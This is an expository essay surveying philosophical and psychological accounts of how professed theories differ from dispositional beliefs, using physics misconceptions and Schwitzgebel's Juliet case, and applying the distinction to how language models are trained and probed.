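# Telling a language model's dispositional beliefs from the theories it endorses when asked

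## Believing something and endorsing a theory of it

People often affirm a general theory when asked about it, but predict, plan and act as though a different theory were true. In the standard example, from elementary mechanics, a student who has passed her physics course can recite Newton's first law, that a body with no net force acting on it keeps moving at constant speed in a straight line. Given an overhead drawing of a ball whirling in a circle on a string, and asked to draw where the ball goes if the string breaks, she draws a curve. By the law she recited, the ball leaves in a straight line, since only the string was pulling it round. *Naive physics*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported in 1980 that when the psychologists Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green gave this problem to just under fifty students, about a third of whom had never studied physics, 30 per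 cent expected the ball to keep curving.

This student says one thing about motion in general and assumes another when she deals with a particular ball. Her recitation expresses an endorsed theory, a general claim or explanation that a person affirms when asked directly. Her drawing is evidence of a dispositional belief, one that consists in, or shows itself in, how someone tends to act, infer and react across many situations, whether or not she ever puts it into words. One drawing is weak evidence, because it might be a slip. The evidence would be stronger if she also let go of a sling at the wrong moment and looked surprised when a marble left a curved tube in a straight line.

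A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also endorse a theory that doesn't match its beliefs. The mismatch is harder to see in a model because it has trained on most of the theories anyone might ask it about.

### Saying as one disposition among many

Philosophers usually explain dispositional belief by contrasting it with occurrent belief, which is a belief that is currently in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. He holds this belief occurrently only when the thought crosses his mind, which happens now and then. The rest of the time he holds it dispositionally, much as a woman can be someone who runs a six-minute mile even while she is asleep.

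The physics student's endorsement of Newton's law, like her belief about the ball, persists while she sleeps, since she would recite the law if someone woke her and asked. The endorsement and the belief differ in breadth, not in whether they persist.

Someone who believes a claim will, other things being equal, agree when she hears it, be surprised if it turns out false, accept what follows from it once she sees that it follows, and rely on it in carrying out her plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists these tendencies in its account of dispositionalism, the view that believing something consists in having such tendencies. Agreement is the most often cited of the several tendencies, and it requires that the person understand the language, want to reveal her real opinion and be physically able to speak. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems can have beliefs and desires, notes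 that some dispositionalists also count tendencies to form further mental states and to have conscious experiences.

The paper quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines believing that P as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires in a world where P, together with one's other beliefs, were true. Suppose the student wants to hit a post with the whirling ball, and she lets go at the point from which a curving path would carry the ball to the post. Her action would get her what she wants in a world where released balls curve, so by Stalnaker's definition she believes that they do, whatever she wrote in the exam.

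A person's tendency to answer a question in a certain way is itself a disposition. The useful contrast is between this narrow disposition and a wide pattern of relying on that answer being true. Philosophers disagree about whether the wide pattern is the belief or only an outward sign of something stored in the mind. The phrase "consists in, or shows itself in" leaves that open, since an observer has to judge what someone believes from the pattern in either case.

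An observer cannot infer a belief from a single act alone. A person who expects rain will take an umbrella only if she thinks it will keep her dry and she wants to stay dry. Someone who enjoys getting wet leaves the umbrella at home, even though she expects rain just as firmly. Every inference from conduct to belief therefore depends on assumptions about what else the person believes and wants, and the same will hold for inferences about machines.

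### Four combinations

A person may or may not affirm a given general claim when asked, and may or may not rely on it in the rest of her behavior, which gives four combinations.

People usually act on the beliefs they state, and when they do, nobody notices that stating a belief and acting on it are different things. Heddy, another character from the Stanford Encyclopedia, boards up her windows, makes phone calls and stocks up on provisions. If she also tells her neighbours that a hurricane may be coming, her words and her conduct are evidence of the same belief.

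A person who neither states nor uses a claim usually has some other belief about the subject. Under Newton's third law, two bodies push on each other with equal force. Someone who has never heard of this law will usually expect a heavy truck to push harder than a light car when they collide. She uses this belief in place of Newton's law, though she may never have stated it. A teacher therefore has to displace that belief as well as teach the law.

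Physics classrooms have produced the best-known cases of people who can state a principle but don't use it. The physicist David Hestenes helped design the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test in everyday language that makes students choose between Newtonian answers and common-sense alternatives. His paper *Who needs Physics Education Research!?* (1998) reports that in a typical university course, nearly 80 per cent of students could state Newton's third law at the beginning, but fewer than 15 per cent fully understood it at the end, as measured by the test. These figures come from different measures at different times, and full understanding is a strict standard, so the other students may still have made some use of the law. But even if everyone who fully understood the law could already state it at the beginning, close to two thirds of the class could also state it then and did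 not fully understand it by the end.

Eric Mazur gave the same test to his own students at Harvard. Harvard Magazine's *Eric Mazur on new interactive teaching techniques* reports that one of them asked whether she should answer according to what he had taught her or according to "how I usually think about these things". She knew that she had two sets of answers, and she could tell which came from the theory she endorsed and which from the one she normally used. She had held both theories at once and used them on different occasions.

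It is just as familiar for people to use a belief without stating it, though this attracts less worry. English speakers say "a small red box" and find that "a red small box" sounds wrong, but few of them could state the rule they are following. Others could state their belief but choose not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an imagined Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps quiet about it, though his belief shows in the disapproval he feels and in what he says to himself. An observer may not be able to tell whether someone can't state a belief or won't. This distinction matters for language models because developers train them to give some answers and withhold others.

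Many cases fall between these four combinations. A small child learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" long before she knows what doctors do. Over some years she acquires the expectations and inferences that make the sentence a belief, with no definite moment at which she starts to believe it. A person can also use a principle in some tasks but not in others. The undergraduates whom Hestenes tested in the southwestern United States could apply the third law to numerical problems, which is more than reciting it, yet many of them still said that the heavy truck pushes harder than the light car, as Mazur told Harvard Magazine. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* describes an experiment in which the same people drew the path of a ball cut loose from a pendulum and, in a separate task, tried to catch it. Somebody might draw one path and reach for another, in which case "what she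 uses" would depend on the task.

People can also deliberately rely on a theory they don't believe. An engineer may compute the load on a bridge with Newtonian mechanics even though she thinks Einstein's theory is the true one. Philosophers call this acceptance, a decision to treat a claim as settled for some purpose. Because she relies on Newtonian mechanics only for the job, her reliance is weak evidence that she believes it.

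### How language models are trained and prompted

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower a penalty. For each token in the training text, the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is near zero when the model confidently predicts the right token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one. To write, the program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

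Developers first run this procedure over an enormous amount of writing, including books and web pages, in a stage called pretraining. Some of that text states theories outright, but much of it shows people acting on what they believe without stating it. In a novel, for example, a woman hears a key in the door and pushes a letter under the cushion. Predicting the next sentence calls for folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions, together with the general claims people make about it. A psychology textbook may offer quite a different theory of the same behaviour, and predicting its next sentence calls for knowing what textbooks say.

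The penalty does not require these two kinds of knowledge to agree. A model can learn to finish the sentence "For every action there is" as a textbook would, and also learn to continue a bystander's account of a road accident as a bystander would, saying that the truck pushed harder. Both are good predictions of the text. A model with the split that Mazur found in his students would be accurately reproducing what people have written.

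A pretrained model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it further on sample conversations in which an assistant responds helpfully, then use reinforcement learning, which makes a response more likely if human raters or automated graders score it well. Much of this training directly shapes how the model answers questions, so it can change what the model says more than what it relies on in other tasks. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens in a given case.

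Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of text. Post-training includes a good deal of it, and outside researchers can do it too when a developer publishes the weights. A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's words, often with instructions or a role to play. It doesn't change the weights, but it can shift answers considerably. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, gave ten models a questionnaire about beliefs such as being incapable or being lovable. In six of the ten, before any fine-tuning, the belief the model chose most often changed with the system prompt.

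Many current models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the rest, so a theory it writes down can steer its conclusion. A model that first writes out Newton's third law and then works through the collision between the truck and the car is a little like a student with her notes open. It is using the theory on that occasion, but it may not use it when it has to answer at once, or when the collision comes up in a story and nobody has mentioned physics.

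It is unclear who or what would hold a belief. A model's weights stay the same across millions of conversations, while the text differs in each. An instance is a model together with the text in one context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. A persona is a character, such as the default assistant, whose way of speaking and acting the model produces. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat the underlying model, the instance and the persona as rival candidates for the owner of a belief. They let models reason for a while and then questioned several continuations of the same reasoning separately. The beliefs they inferred shifted as the reasoning went on, which gives some reason to attribute beliefs to instances.

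Smolin and Wilder also treat the response to any one prompt as a noisy measurement of a belief, not as the belief itself. A model's stated answer is what it says when asked directly whether something is so. Its revealed belief is what its predictions or choices imply it takes to be so when nobody asks directly. A bet or a forecast can reveal a belief in this sense, but the inference needs an assumption about what the model is trying to achieve (the umbrella problem).

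### Text that states a theory

Theory-laden text states, teaches or argues for a theory of the matter in question. A physics textbook is theory-laden about motion, and an essay on how AI systems behave is theory-laden about AI systems. A criminology textbook is theory-laden about motive, but a detective novel may not be, because it can rely on assumptions about motive throughout without ever stating a theory of it.

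A model's stated answer is weaker evidence of its beliefs when its training text includes the theory it states. A student who recites Newton's third law shows her teacher that she has encountered it and remembers it. A language model can probably recite Newton's laws and nearly any other published theory, including theories of how language models behave, so hearing it recite one provides little new information. A model's statement that it would act in a certain way may reflect its own tendency or repeat an essay from its training data, and the wording could be the same in either case.

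The first question is how believing differs from endorsing, and whether the distinction applies to a language model at all. The second is how to test for it in a system that has already trained on the textbook. The third is how training on theory-laden text affects a model's stated answers and the wider pattern of its predictions and choices. Even text that only displays a belief can affect both. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on brief first-person reactions to everyday events, of which at most 1.2 per cent contained a word naming the belief behind them. On parts of the questionnaire that the training did not cover, the models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often. Models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable also answered "I don't know" to factual questions whose answers they knew about three to six times as often as models trained on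 the opposite belief.

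## Philosophical accounts of why profession and belief come apart

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a white philosophy professor named Juliet. She has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case that the races are equally intelligent compelling, and will argue for it sincerely. But when she looks out over a new class, some students look brighter to her than others, and the black students never do. A good comment from a black student surprises her more than the same comment from a white or Asian student would, although her black students make good comments just as often. Her bias affects how she grades and guides discussion. When she helps hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent than she needs for a white applicant. She may know she is biased and try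 to correct for it, but she can't monitor herself constantly, and some of her attempts are condescending.

The physics student who draws a curved path may not have understood Newton's law, but Juliet understands the claim that the races are equally intelligent, knows the evidence for it and means what she says. Philosophers still disagree about whether she believes it. Some would say she does, some that she believes the opposite, and others that she believes both, switches between them or is somewhere in the middle. They could all accept the same description of her behaviour, but they disagree about which parts of it count towards belief and whether something inside her would settle the question.

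### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Gilbert Ryle, writing in 1949, thought of a belief as a "multi-track" disposition, one that shows itself in many ways, of which talking is only one. Salt's disposition to dissolve, by contrast, shows itself in only one way, when somebody puts the salt in water. Ryle's example was a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. She tells people that it is thin, objects when somebody denies it and draws conclusions from it. She also skates warily, shudders, pictures accidents and warns the others.

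Building on this idea, Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, defines believing that P as matching the dispositional stereotype for believing that P closely enough and in the right respects. Roughly, a thing has a disposition if it will enter a certain state, or is likely to, when a certain condition holds. A stereotype is a cluster of properties that people readily associate with something, as they associate stripes and four legs with tigers. A tiger with three legs is still a tiger, though not a stereotypical one. In a dispositional stereotype, the properties are dispositions. The one for a hot temper includes getting angry at small provocations and taking a long time to cool down. What counts as a close enough match varies with the context, and Schwitzgebel leaves it to the judgement of whoever is describing the believer.

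The stereotype includes three main kinds of disposition. Behavioural dispositions are tendencies to say and do things, phenomenal dispositions are tendencies to have certain conscious experiences, and cognitive dispositions are tendencies to draw conclusions or enter other mental states that can't be fully described by how they feel. Juliet is divided within each kind, not simply between her words and her deeds. She defends equality in debate but undervalues a black student's essay. She feels sincere assent when she tells herself that the races are equal, but feels surprise when the essay turns out to be excellent. She reasons from equality when the topic is discrimination, but doesn't conclude that the black applicant in front of her is as likely to be clever as any other applicant.

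No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief. Sincere assent comes closest to being sufficient, but people sometimes deceive themselves or assent to sentences they don't really understand.

A person can lack some of the dispositions that go with a belief and still hold it. Someone who believes there is beer in his fridge may be too stingy to offer any to a thirsty guest, and his stinginess excuses the lapse. Schwitzgebel thinks no rule will separate excusable lapses from the rest, but he gives a rough guide. A lapse is easier to excuse if it is confined to a narrow set of circumstances and gives no reason to expect others. A man who trembles on a glass floor high above the ground still believes that the floor will hold him, since the trembling is almost the only thing that doesn't fit the belief. Juliet's lapses occur in the classroom, on the hiring committee and in conversation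 with a cashier, and they include her judgements about particular people. If all of these could be excused, any claim about what someone believes could be defended in the same way.

Schwitzgebel concludes that Juliet is in between believing and not believing that the races are equally intelligent. He compares her to a computer that almost always runs well but tends to be unstable just after a print job. Its owner can call it stable if his son wants to play games on it during a flight, and unstable if a friend wants to print her dissertation. A careful owner would instead say when it is likely to crash. Similarly, somebody who only wants to know which side Juliet will take in a debate can say that she believes the races are equally intelligent, while a black student warning a friend about her class can fairly say that she doesn't.

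Being in between believing and not believing something is different from being unsure of it. Juliet has no doubts when she considers the question, so describing her as 60 per cent confident would be misleading. A single number would also leave out which of her dispositions fit the belief and which do not, and this information matters most for predicting what she will do.

Other philosophers who start from dispositions reach firmer verdicts. David Hunter, as Schwitzgebel reports, holds that a person can be alienated from her own belief, much as a smoker can want a cigarette and disown the desire. On this account, Juliet believes that black people are less intelligent and also judges that belief to be false. Schwitzgebel admits that he would lean towards this answer if forced to choose, because it fits her daily conduct better. But he objects that it excludes her considered view of the evidence,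 and everything she does because of it, from what she believes. She would also have to say, "I believe this, and it is false," which nobody says. Hunter could reply that a sentence can be odd to say and still be true, which Schwitzgebel concedes, so Schwitzgebel's case against the account depends mostly on the first objection.

Darrell Rowbottom would say that Juliet's degree of belief changes with her surroundings. In a public debate she is confident that the races are equal, but she is much less confident when she surveys a new class. Schwitzgebel asks what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. He adds that she can have both reactions at once, for example when she agrees with the conclusion of a black student's essay on racial equality but undervalues the essay. Rowbottom has since defended the view in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* and proposed two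 mechanisms for the shifts. He could perhaps answer the question about the lawn by listing how confident Juliet would be in each situation, but that list would be much like Schwitzgebel's own description of her.

### Belief as a stored representation

A dispositional account describes the division in Juliet without explaining it. Similarly, calling a glass fragile means that it will probably break if something hits it, but doesn't explain what about the glass makes it break. Representationalists think a theory of belief should provide this kind of explanation. They hold that a person who believes that P has a representation with the content P stored in her mind, which she can retrieve and reason with. For example, someone reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and thinks no more about it. Days later, she remembers it while watching a video about molluscs and tells her daughter. The stored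 representation explains why she could tell her daughter and why she did so then.

Believing something requires a representation that is available for reasoning and planning, which rules out the representations produced by the early stages of vision. The philosopher Jerry Fodor took the representations involved in belief to be sentences in an inner language of thought, while others have argued that they are more like maps.

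Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, use such a theory to explain people like Juliet. They think a mind keeps its beliefs in several separate stores, or fragments, which may contradict one another. They take an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that a certain railway ran east to west, and that the two were parallel. He could believe all three because he didn't consider them together. Juliet, on this account, has an egalitarian belief in one fragment and a racist belief in another. She uses the first when she speaks and plans consciously, and the second produces low-level behaviour, such as crossing the street to avoid someone. Her behaviour in a given situation depends on which fragment she draws on.

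Schwitzgebel objected that saying Juliet believes both a claim and its negation only causes confusion, like calling a computer both reliable and unreliable. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that saying she holds both beliefs describes what her mind contains, and so is more informative than listing her reactions. They accept that, as a result, a scientific theory of belief will often conflict with what people ordinarily say about who believes what.

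Their main argument against dispositionalism is that a disposition to act produces no action without some mental event, just as a fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. The obvious candidate for that event, they argue, is the activation of a representation. A dispositionalist might reply that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition. But if that is a brain state, nobody has found brain areas that correspond to particular beliefs, and if it is a psychological state, it is probably a representation.

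They support the argument with experiments, including one in which people sorted playing cards. Those told to make a pile of spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than those told to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, even though the two piles contain the same cards. The difference makes sense if the groups stored different descriptions of the task, the second containing two negations, and applied them to every card. A dispositionalist can say that the second group was disposed to sort slowly, but this only restates the result.

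Another experiment comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when something conflicts with their beliefs. Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people turn knobs, a dull and pointless task, and then asked them to tell others who were waiting that it had been fun. They paid some people $20 for this and others $1, and those paid $1 later said they had liked the task more. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, whereas people who had lied for $1 had evidence that they had behaved badly, which conflicted with their belief that they were good. They removed the conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun. This kind of explanation treats beliefs as states that affect one another, not only as patterns in what people do.

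Schwitzgebel can accept most of this evidence. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he allows that stored representations may explain people's dispositions, but denies that believing something consists in storing one. Suppose some aliens say there is beer in the fridge, go there when they want one and feel surprised when they find none. He thinks we should say they believe there is beer in the fridge, whatever we later find inside them. He calls this view superficialism because it holds that the facts about belief lie on the surface, in what someone is disposed to do, experience and conclude. A representationalist could reply that we would only be guessing that the aliens had beliefs, and might have to withdraw the guess after looking inside them.

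He also argues that representationalists can't say which beliefs a person has stored. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), he imagines Cynthia, who has some bottles of Lucky Lager, a cheap beer, in the door of her fridge. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there are at least three cheap beers in the kitchen, that there are fewer than a hundred bottles, and so on. If such beliefs vary along nine dimensions, such as brand, number and location, and each dimension can take ten values, she has a billion beliefs about this beer. Storing even 1 per cent of them would require ten million representations.

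The usual answer is that Cynthia stores a few core beliefs and holds the rest tacitly, meaning that she can quickly derive them. Schwitzgebel objects that people can quickly derive many things they don't yet believe. Anyone who knows that a number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3 can quickly work out that 112 isn't divisible by 3, but few people believed this before doing the sum. The answer also has trouble with someone who stores a contradiction, since everything follows from a contradiction in standard logic, and she would then tacitly believe everything. Storing beliefs in separate fragments would help, because a person who never brings the two halves of a contradiction together won't derive anything from the contradiction.

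Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that experiments could show which beliefs a person has stored. Inferring something takes longer than retrieving it, other things being equal, so someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should agree with it faster than with the claim that there are fewer than 127. Schwitzgebel accepts that response times might be a start, but he doubts that anyone could tell how much of that time a person spends on inference and how much on understanding the sentence.

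Schwitzgebel then presents representationalists with a dilemma. They could say that a person stores the representation P whenever she has all the dispositions of someone who believes that P, but then they differ from him only in wording. Or they could make definite claims about how the mind is built, but those claims could be wrong, and he expects they would be. He suspects that talk of storing and retrieving simple sentences greatly oversimplifies what happens in the mind, which is perhaps as hard to interpret as the inside of a deep learning system.

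The experiments give good reason to think that people's minds contain structured representations, but much less reason to think that Juliet's mind contains two sentences about race, each in its own store. To show that, an experimenter would need evidence that a single stored item underlies her grading, hiring decisions and surprise. For instance, the experimenter could change one of these and see whether the others changed with it. If each changed separately, it would be more accurate to say that she has many small habits than that she has a hidden racist belief.

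### Accounts that divide belief in two

Several philosophers have responded to such cases by distinguishing two mental states, but they disagree about which one should be called belief.

In 1971, Ronald de Sousa compared assenting to a sentence to betting on its truth. A person can be more or less confident that the sentence is true, but either places the bet or doesn't. Daniel Dennett took up the idea in his essay *How to Change Your Mind* and called the result of such a bet an opinion. On his view, beliefs are the states we attribute to a creature to predict what it will do, so a dog can have beliefs, but only creatures with a language can have opinions. Juliet has bet on the sentence "All races are equally intelligent", so that is her opinion. We can use it to predict what she will say and defend, but to predict how she will treat her students we need her beliefs, which are not egalitarian.

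Juliet's opinion, however, affects more than her speech. When someone says something openly racist, she is shocked immediately, without first having to recall a sentence she endorses. Schwitzgebel raises this point against Fred Sommers, who separates taking a proposition to be true from taking the world to be a certain way, but it applies to opinions too. A defender of Dennett could reply that opinions change people over time. Someone who declares a view in public commits herself to living up to it, and after enough years of trying, some of her reactions will change to match it. This is plausible, but it means that an observer can't assume that every unprompted reaction comes from belief and every sentence from opinion.

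Keith Frankish, who cites Dennett as a precedent, describes two levels of mind in *Mind and Supermind* (2004). Basic beliefs appear in automatic actions and reactions, and come from structures that people share with other animals. A superbelief is a policy of using a claim as a premise in conscious, controlled reasoning, and a person keeps to the policy only if, at the basic level, she wants to. Juliet has a superbelief in equality and basic beliefs that conflict with it. On this account, we should expect her to act on equality when she stops to reason from it, and on her basic beliefs when she is hurried or distracted.

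Grading is a problem for this prediction because it is slow, deliberate work, yet Juliet's bias still affects it. Frankish could answer that Juliet's conscious reasoning may be fair but starts from an automatic impression that an essay is weak. If so, hiding the students' names will help her grade fairly much more than reasoning more carefully will.

L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance looks similar but classifies Juliet's attitudes differently. Cohen defined belief in 1992 as a disposition to feel that something is true when one attends to it, "whether or not one is willing to act, speak, or reason accordingly" (quoted in Schwitzgebel 2017, *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*). To accept a claim is to use it as a premise, as an engineer uses Newtonian mechanics when she works on a bridge. A person can choose what to accept but not what to feel is true. By these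 definitions, Juliet believes that the races are equal, because she feels that it is true whenever she considers the matter. She also accepts it, because she uses it as a premise when she tries to correct her grades.

Cohen's two states agree in Juliet's case, so the difference between them can't explain her bias. Her general belief conflicts with her particular beliefs about black students, because when she attends to one she feels that he is not very bright. Cohen's distinction better fits people who profess a claim without conviction, such as a lawyer who argues from her client's innocence but privately doubts it. Schwitzgebel objects that Cohen's definition would count people as believing whatever they feel sure of, however they live. Cohen could answer that the definition keeps belief separate from courage, self-control and everything else that decides whether people act on what they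 feel to be true.

Dan Sperber, an anthropologist and cognitive scientist, distinguished intuitive from reflective beliefs by how people come to hold them. Intuitive beliefs come from perception and from inferences people make without noticing. People hold a reflective belief because another belief supports it, such as the belief that a teacher is trustworthy or that an argument is sound. This explains how people can sincerely hold a claim they only half understand. A pupil may believe that space is curved because her physics teacher says so, with no idea what would be different if it were flat. This belief will determine what she writes in an exam but have little effect on anything else.

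Juliet's belief in equality is reflective, since it rests on studies and arguments, while her impressions of particular students are intuitive. Unlike the pupil, she understands exactly what equality would mean for the next essay she grades, so incomplete understanding can't explain why her belief doesn't affect how she judges it. Sperber's account can still cover her, because reflective beliefs don't have to be half understood. But it then explains only how she acquired the two sets of beliefs, not why the intuitive ones persist when she knows they are wrong.

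Tamar Gendler explains the mismatch between what people profess and how they react with the term alief, which she introduced in two 2008 papers for the state behind habits, automatic reactions and associations that a person can't control. On her account, belief changes in response to evidence and argument, while aliefs change the way habits do. On this view, Juliet believes that the races are equal but has racist aliefs, so more studies won't change her reactions. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, traces the appeal of accounts like this to the thought that beliefs are intelligent states and that only conscious thought and language seem sophisticated enough to involve them.

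Aaron Zimmerman reaches the same conclusion by considering how people praise and criticise each other. He argues that if Juliet believed black people were less intelligent, it should make sense to call her ignorant or show her the evidence, but she already knows the evidence better than most of her critics. Schwitzgebel replies that other criticisms do fit. Her friends can call her assumptions biased, remind her of the evidence when she seems to be neglecting it, and say that deep down she doesn't believe in equality.

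Schwitzgebel argues against Gendler that evidence changes automatic reactions too. When he starts parking in a different lot, he begins to walk a different way when he leaves the office, sometimes at once and without thinking. Somebody who learns that "LOL" means "laughing out loud" and not "lots of love" soon reacts differently to messages that contain it. He also cites a 2009 study by Ashby Plant and colleagues, who reported that implicit prejudice against black people fell sharply as the public was exposed to Barack Obama's presidential campaign. Considered opinions can also be hard to change. Juliet's egalitarianism is part of her politics, and Schwitzgebel suspects that many liberals would be slow to give theirs up if good evidence turned up against it.

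Gendler could make the weaker claim that what Juliet says and how she reacts differ only in how easily they change. One sound argument may be enough to change what she says, whereas her reactions might change only after years of teaching brilliant black students. That difference would be useful to know about her, but it wouldn't justify a sharp line between belief and something else, because habits and opinions both range from very easy to very hard to change.

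### Espoused theory and theory-in-use

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön drew a similar distinction while studying professionals and their organisations. They wanted to know why people who described good practice well often failed to follow it. *Theory in Practice* (1974) distinguishes a person's espoused theory, which is the account she gives when asked how she would act, from her theory-in-use, which governs what she actually does. An observer has to infer the theory-in-use from her conduct, because she may not know what it is or that it differs from her espoused theory.

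Espoused theories and theories-in-use are both theories of how to act, so they are narrower than the beliefs philosophers usually discuss. Juliet's espoused theory would be that she grades every essay on its quality. Her theory-in-use would be something like "assume that a black student's essay is ordinary until it proves otherwise". If the two conflict, Argyris and Schön would expect her grades to follow her theory-in-use, and would not expect to discover that theory by interviewing her.

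An ingenious observer can find a theory to fit almost any past conduct, including conduct that wasn't based on a theory. The best defence is to use the theory to predict something new. If Juliet follows the rule about black students' essays, she should give the same essay a lower grade when she thinks a black student wrote it, and the difference should disappear when she doesn't know the writer's race. A theory that passes such tests is worth having, even if nothing like it is represented in Juliet's mind.

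### Which state to call belief

Some of these disagreements are about facts that experiments could in principle settle, such as whether a single stored item produces Juliet's reactions, or how readily those reactions change when she meets new evidence. Others are about how to use the word "belief", and Schwitzgebel says that his own dispute with Gendler and Zimmerman is partly about this.

Schwitzgebel argues in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* that it matters what we call "belief". People describe each other's beliefs both to report what someone would say and to predict and explain what she will do. Usually one description serves both purposes. If a colleague believes that class starts at two, she will say so and will try to be there at two. Juliet's case requires two descriptions because what she says doesn't match how she generally acts, so philosophers have to decide which one to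 call her belief. Since "belief" is one of the most important words in philosophy, Schwitzgebel wants to reserve it for what he considers more important, how a person acts and reacts in general. He suggests "judgment" for what she sincerely endorses. If endorsement were enough for belief, Juliet could find out whether she believed in equality by asking herself, and her answer would make her look better than her behavior justifies.

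This argument depends on what we want to use the word "belief" for, and Schwitzgebel acknowledges that it has a drawback. If someone asks Juliet whether she believes that the races are equal, "kind of" would be a misleading answer, because the questioner probably wants to know her opinion. She might also resent being told that she doesn't fully believe something she has spent years defending, and it is unclear whether telling her would make her more likely to change.

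The table gives the verdict on Juliet that follows from each account.

| Account | Her sincere claim that the races are equal | Her spontaneous reactions | Does she believe in equality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositional stereotype (Schwitzgebel) | A judgment, and part of the pattern that makes up belief | Another part of the same pattern | In between |
| Alienated belief (Hunter) | A judgment that her own belief is false | Belief | No, she believes the opposite |
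| Shifting degrees of belief (Rowbottom) | High confidence in a debate | Low confidence in the classroom | It depends on the situation |
| Fragmented representations (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum) | A belief stored in one fragment | A contrary belief stored in another | Yes, and she also believes the opposite |
| Belief and opinion (de Sousa, Dennett) | Opinion | Belief | No, it is only her opinion |
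| Belief and acceptance (Cohen) | Both belief and acceptance | Contrary beliefs about particular people | Yes |
| Intuitive and reflective belief (Sperber) | Reflective belief | Intuitive beliefs | Yes, reflectively |
| Two levels (Frankish) | Superbelief | Basic beliefs | Yes at the upper level, no at the basic one |
| Belief and alief (Gendler) | Belief | Alief | Yes |
| Espoused theory and theory-in-use (Argyris and Schön) | Part of her espoused theory | Evidence of her theory-in-use | No verdict, but her conduct follows the theory-in-use |

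## Experiments on people: taught theories and everyday thinking

Juliet is an invented case, so Schwitzgebel could decide how she reacts. Psychologists who study real people have to measure both the theories people endorse and the theories they use. Psychologists can ask people what they believe, or set a task that depends on a belief and infer the belief from people's responses or response times. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, social psychologists who speak of "explicit" and "implicit" beliefs are usually distinguishing these two kinds of test, and they leave open how the mind stores either belief. But small changes in how the experimenter presents a task can change the result.

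### What people use and what they agree with

Folk psychology includes both a practice and a set of claims. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, list five things normal adults can do. They describe one another's states of mind, as in "Anna thinks there is someone knocking at the door", and use these descriptions to explain why Anna is looking through the peep-hole. They predict behaviour, usually correctly. For example, almost everyone expects a motorist to stop at a red light. They also anticipate behaviour without saying anything. When a baseball umpire throws out a star player, spectators look at the hot-tempered manager because they expect him to come storming out. Finally, they agree with general claims about the mind, for example that someone who believes all scorpions are poisonous, and learns that Henry's pet is a scorpion, will typically come to believe that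 Henry's pet is poisonous.

David Lewis called these general claims platitudes. Almost everyone accepts them and knows that almost everyone else does. Stich and Ravenscroft give two reasons to doubt that people predict each other's behaviour by applying the platitudes. First, people agree with far too many platitudes to have stored them all, since anyone who accepts the one about scorpions will accept similar ones about spiders and jellyfish. Second, the platitudes leave out too much, since a full account of how people predict each other would almost certainly need rules that people can't state and might not recognise. Similarly, if Noam Chomsky is roughly right about how speakers judge sentences, most speakers would need a crash course in linguistics to understand the rules they are using.

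People may predict each other's behavior without using a set of claims. Stich and Ravenscroft borrow a picture from Jerry Fodor, in which a little man in the head looks up a book of instructions whenever his owner wants to tie her shoes. An instruction such as "take the left free end of the shoelace in the left hand" isn't true or false, though it can work well or badly. If people predict each other by following instructions of this kind, they aren't using a theory that could agree or conflict with the platitudes. They might instead imagine themselves in someone else's position, use their own decision-making to work out what they would do, and expect the other person to do the same. Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman defended this view, known as simulation theory. Stich and Ravenscroft doubt that it fits the experiments, but they point out that people would still agree with the platitudes even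 if simulation theory were true.

A survey of platitudes is therefore poor evidence of how people predict behaviour. People's agreement with the platitudes may come from whatever they use to make predictions, just as judgements about grammar come from the rules of grammar, but very different sets of rules could produce the same judgements. Accurate predictions also don't show which general claims a person would accept. Stich and Ravenscroft were writing about eliminativism, the view that beliefs and desires don't exist and that folk psychology is as mistaken as the theory of witches. A philosopher who accepts this view rejects most of the platitudes but still expects the motorist to stop at the red light.

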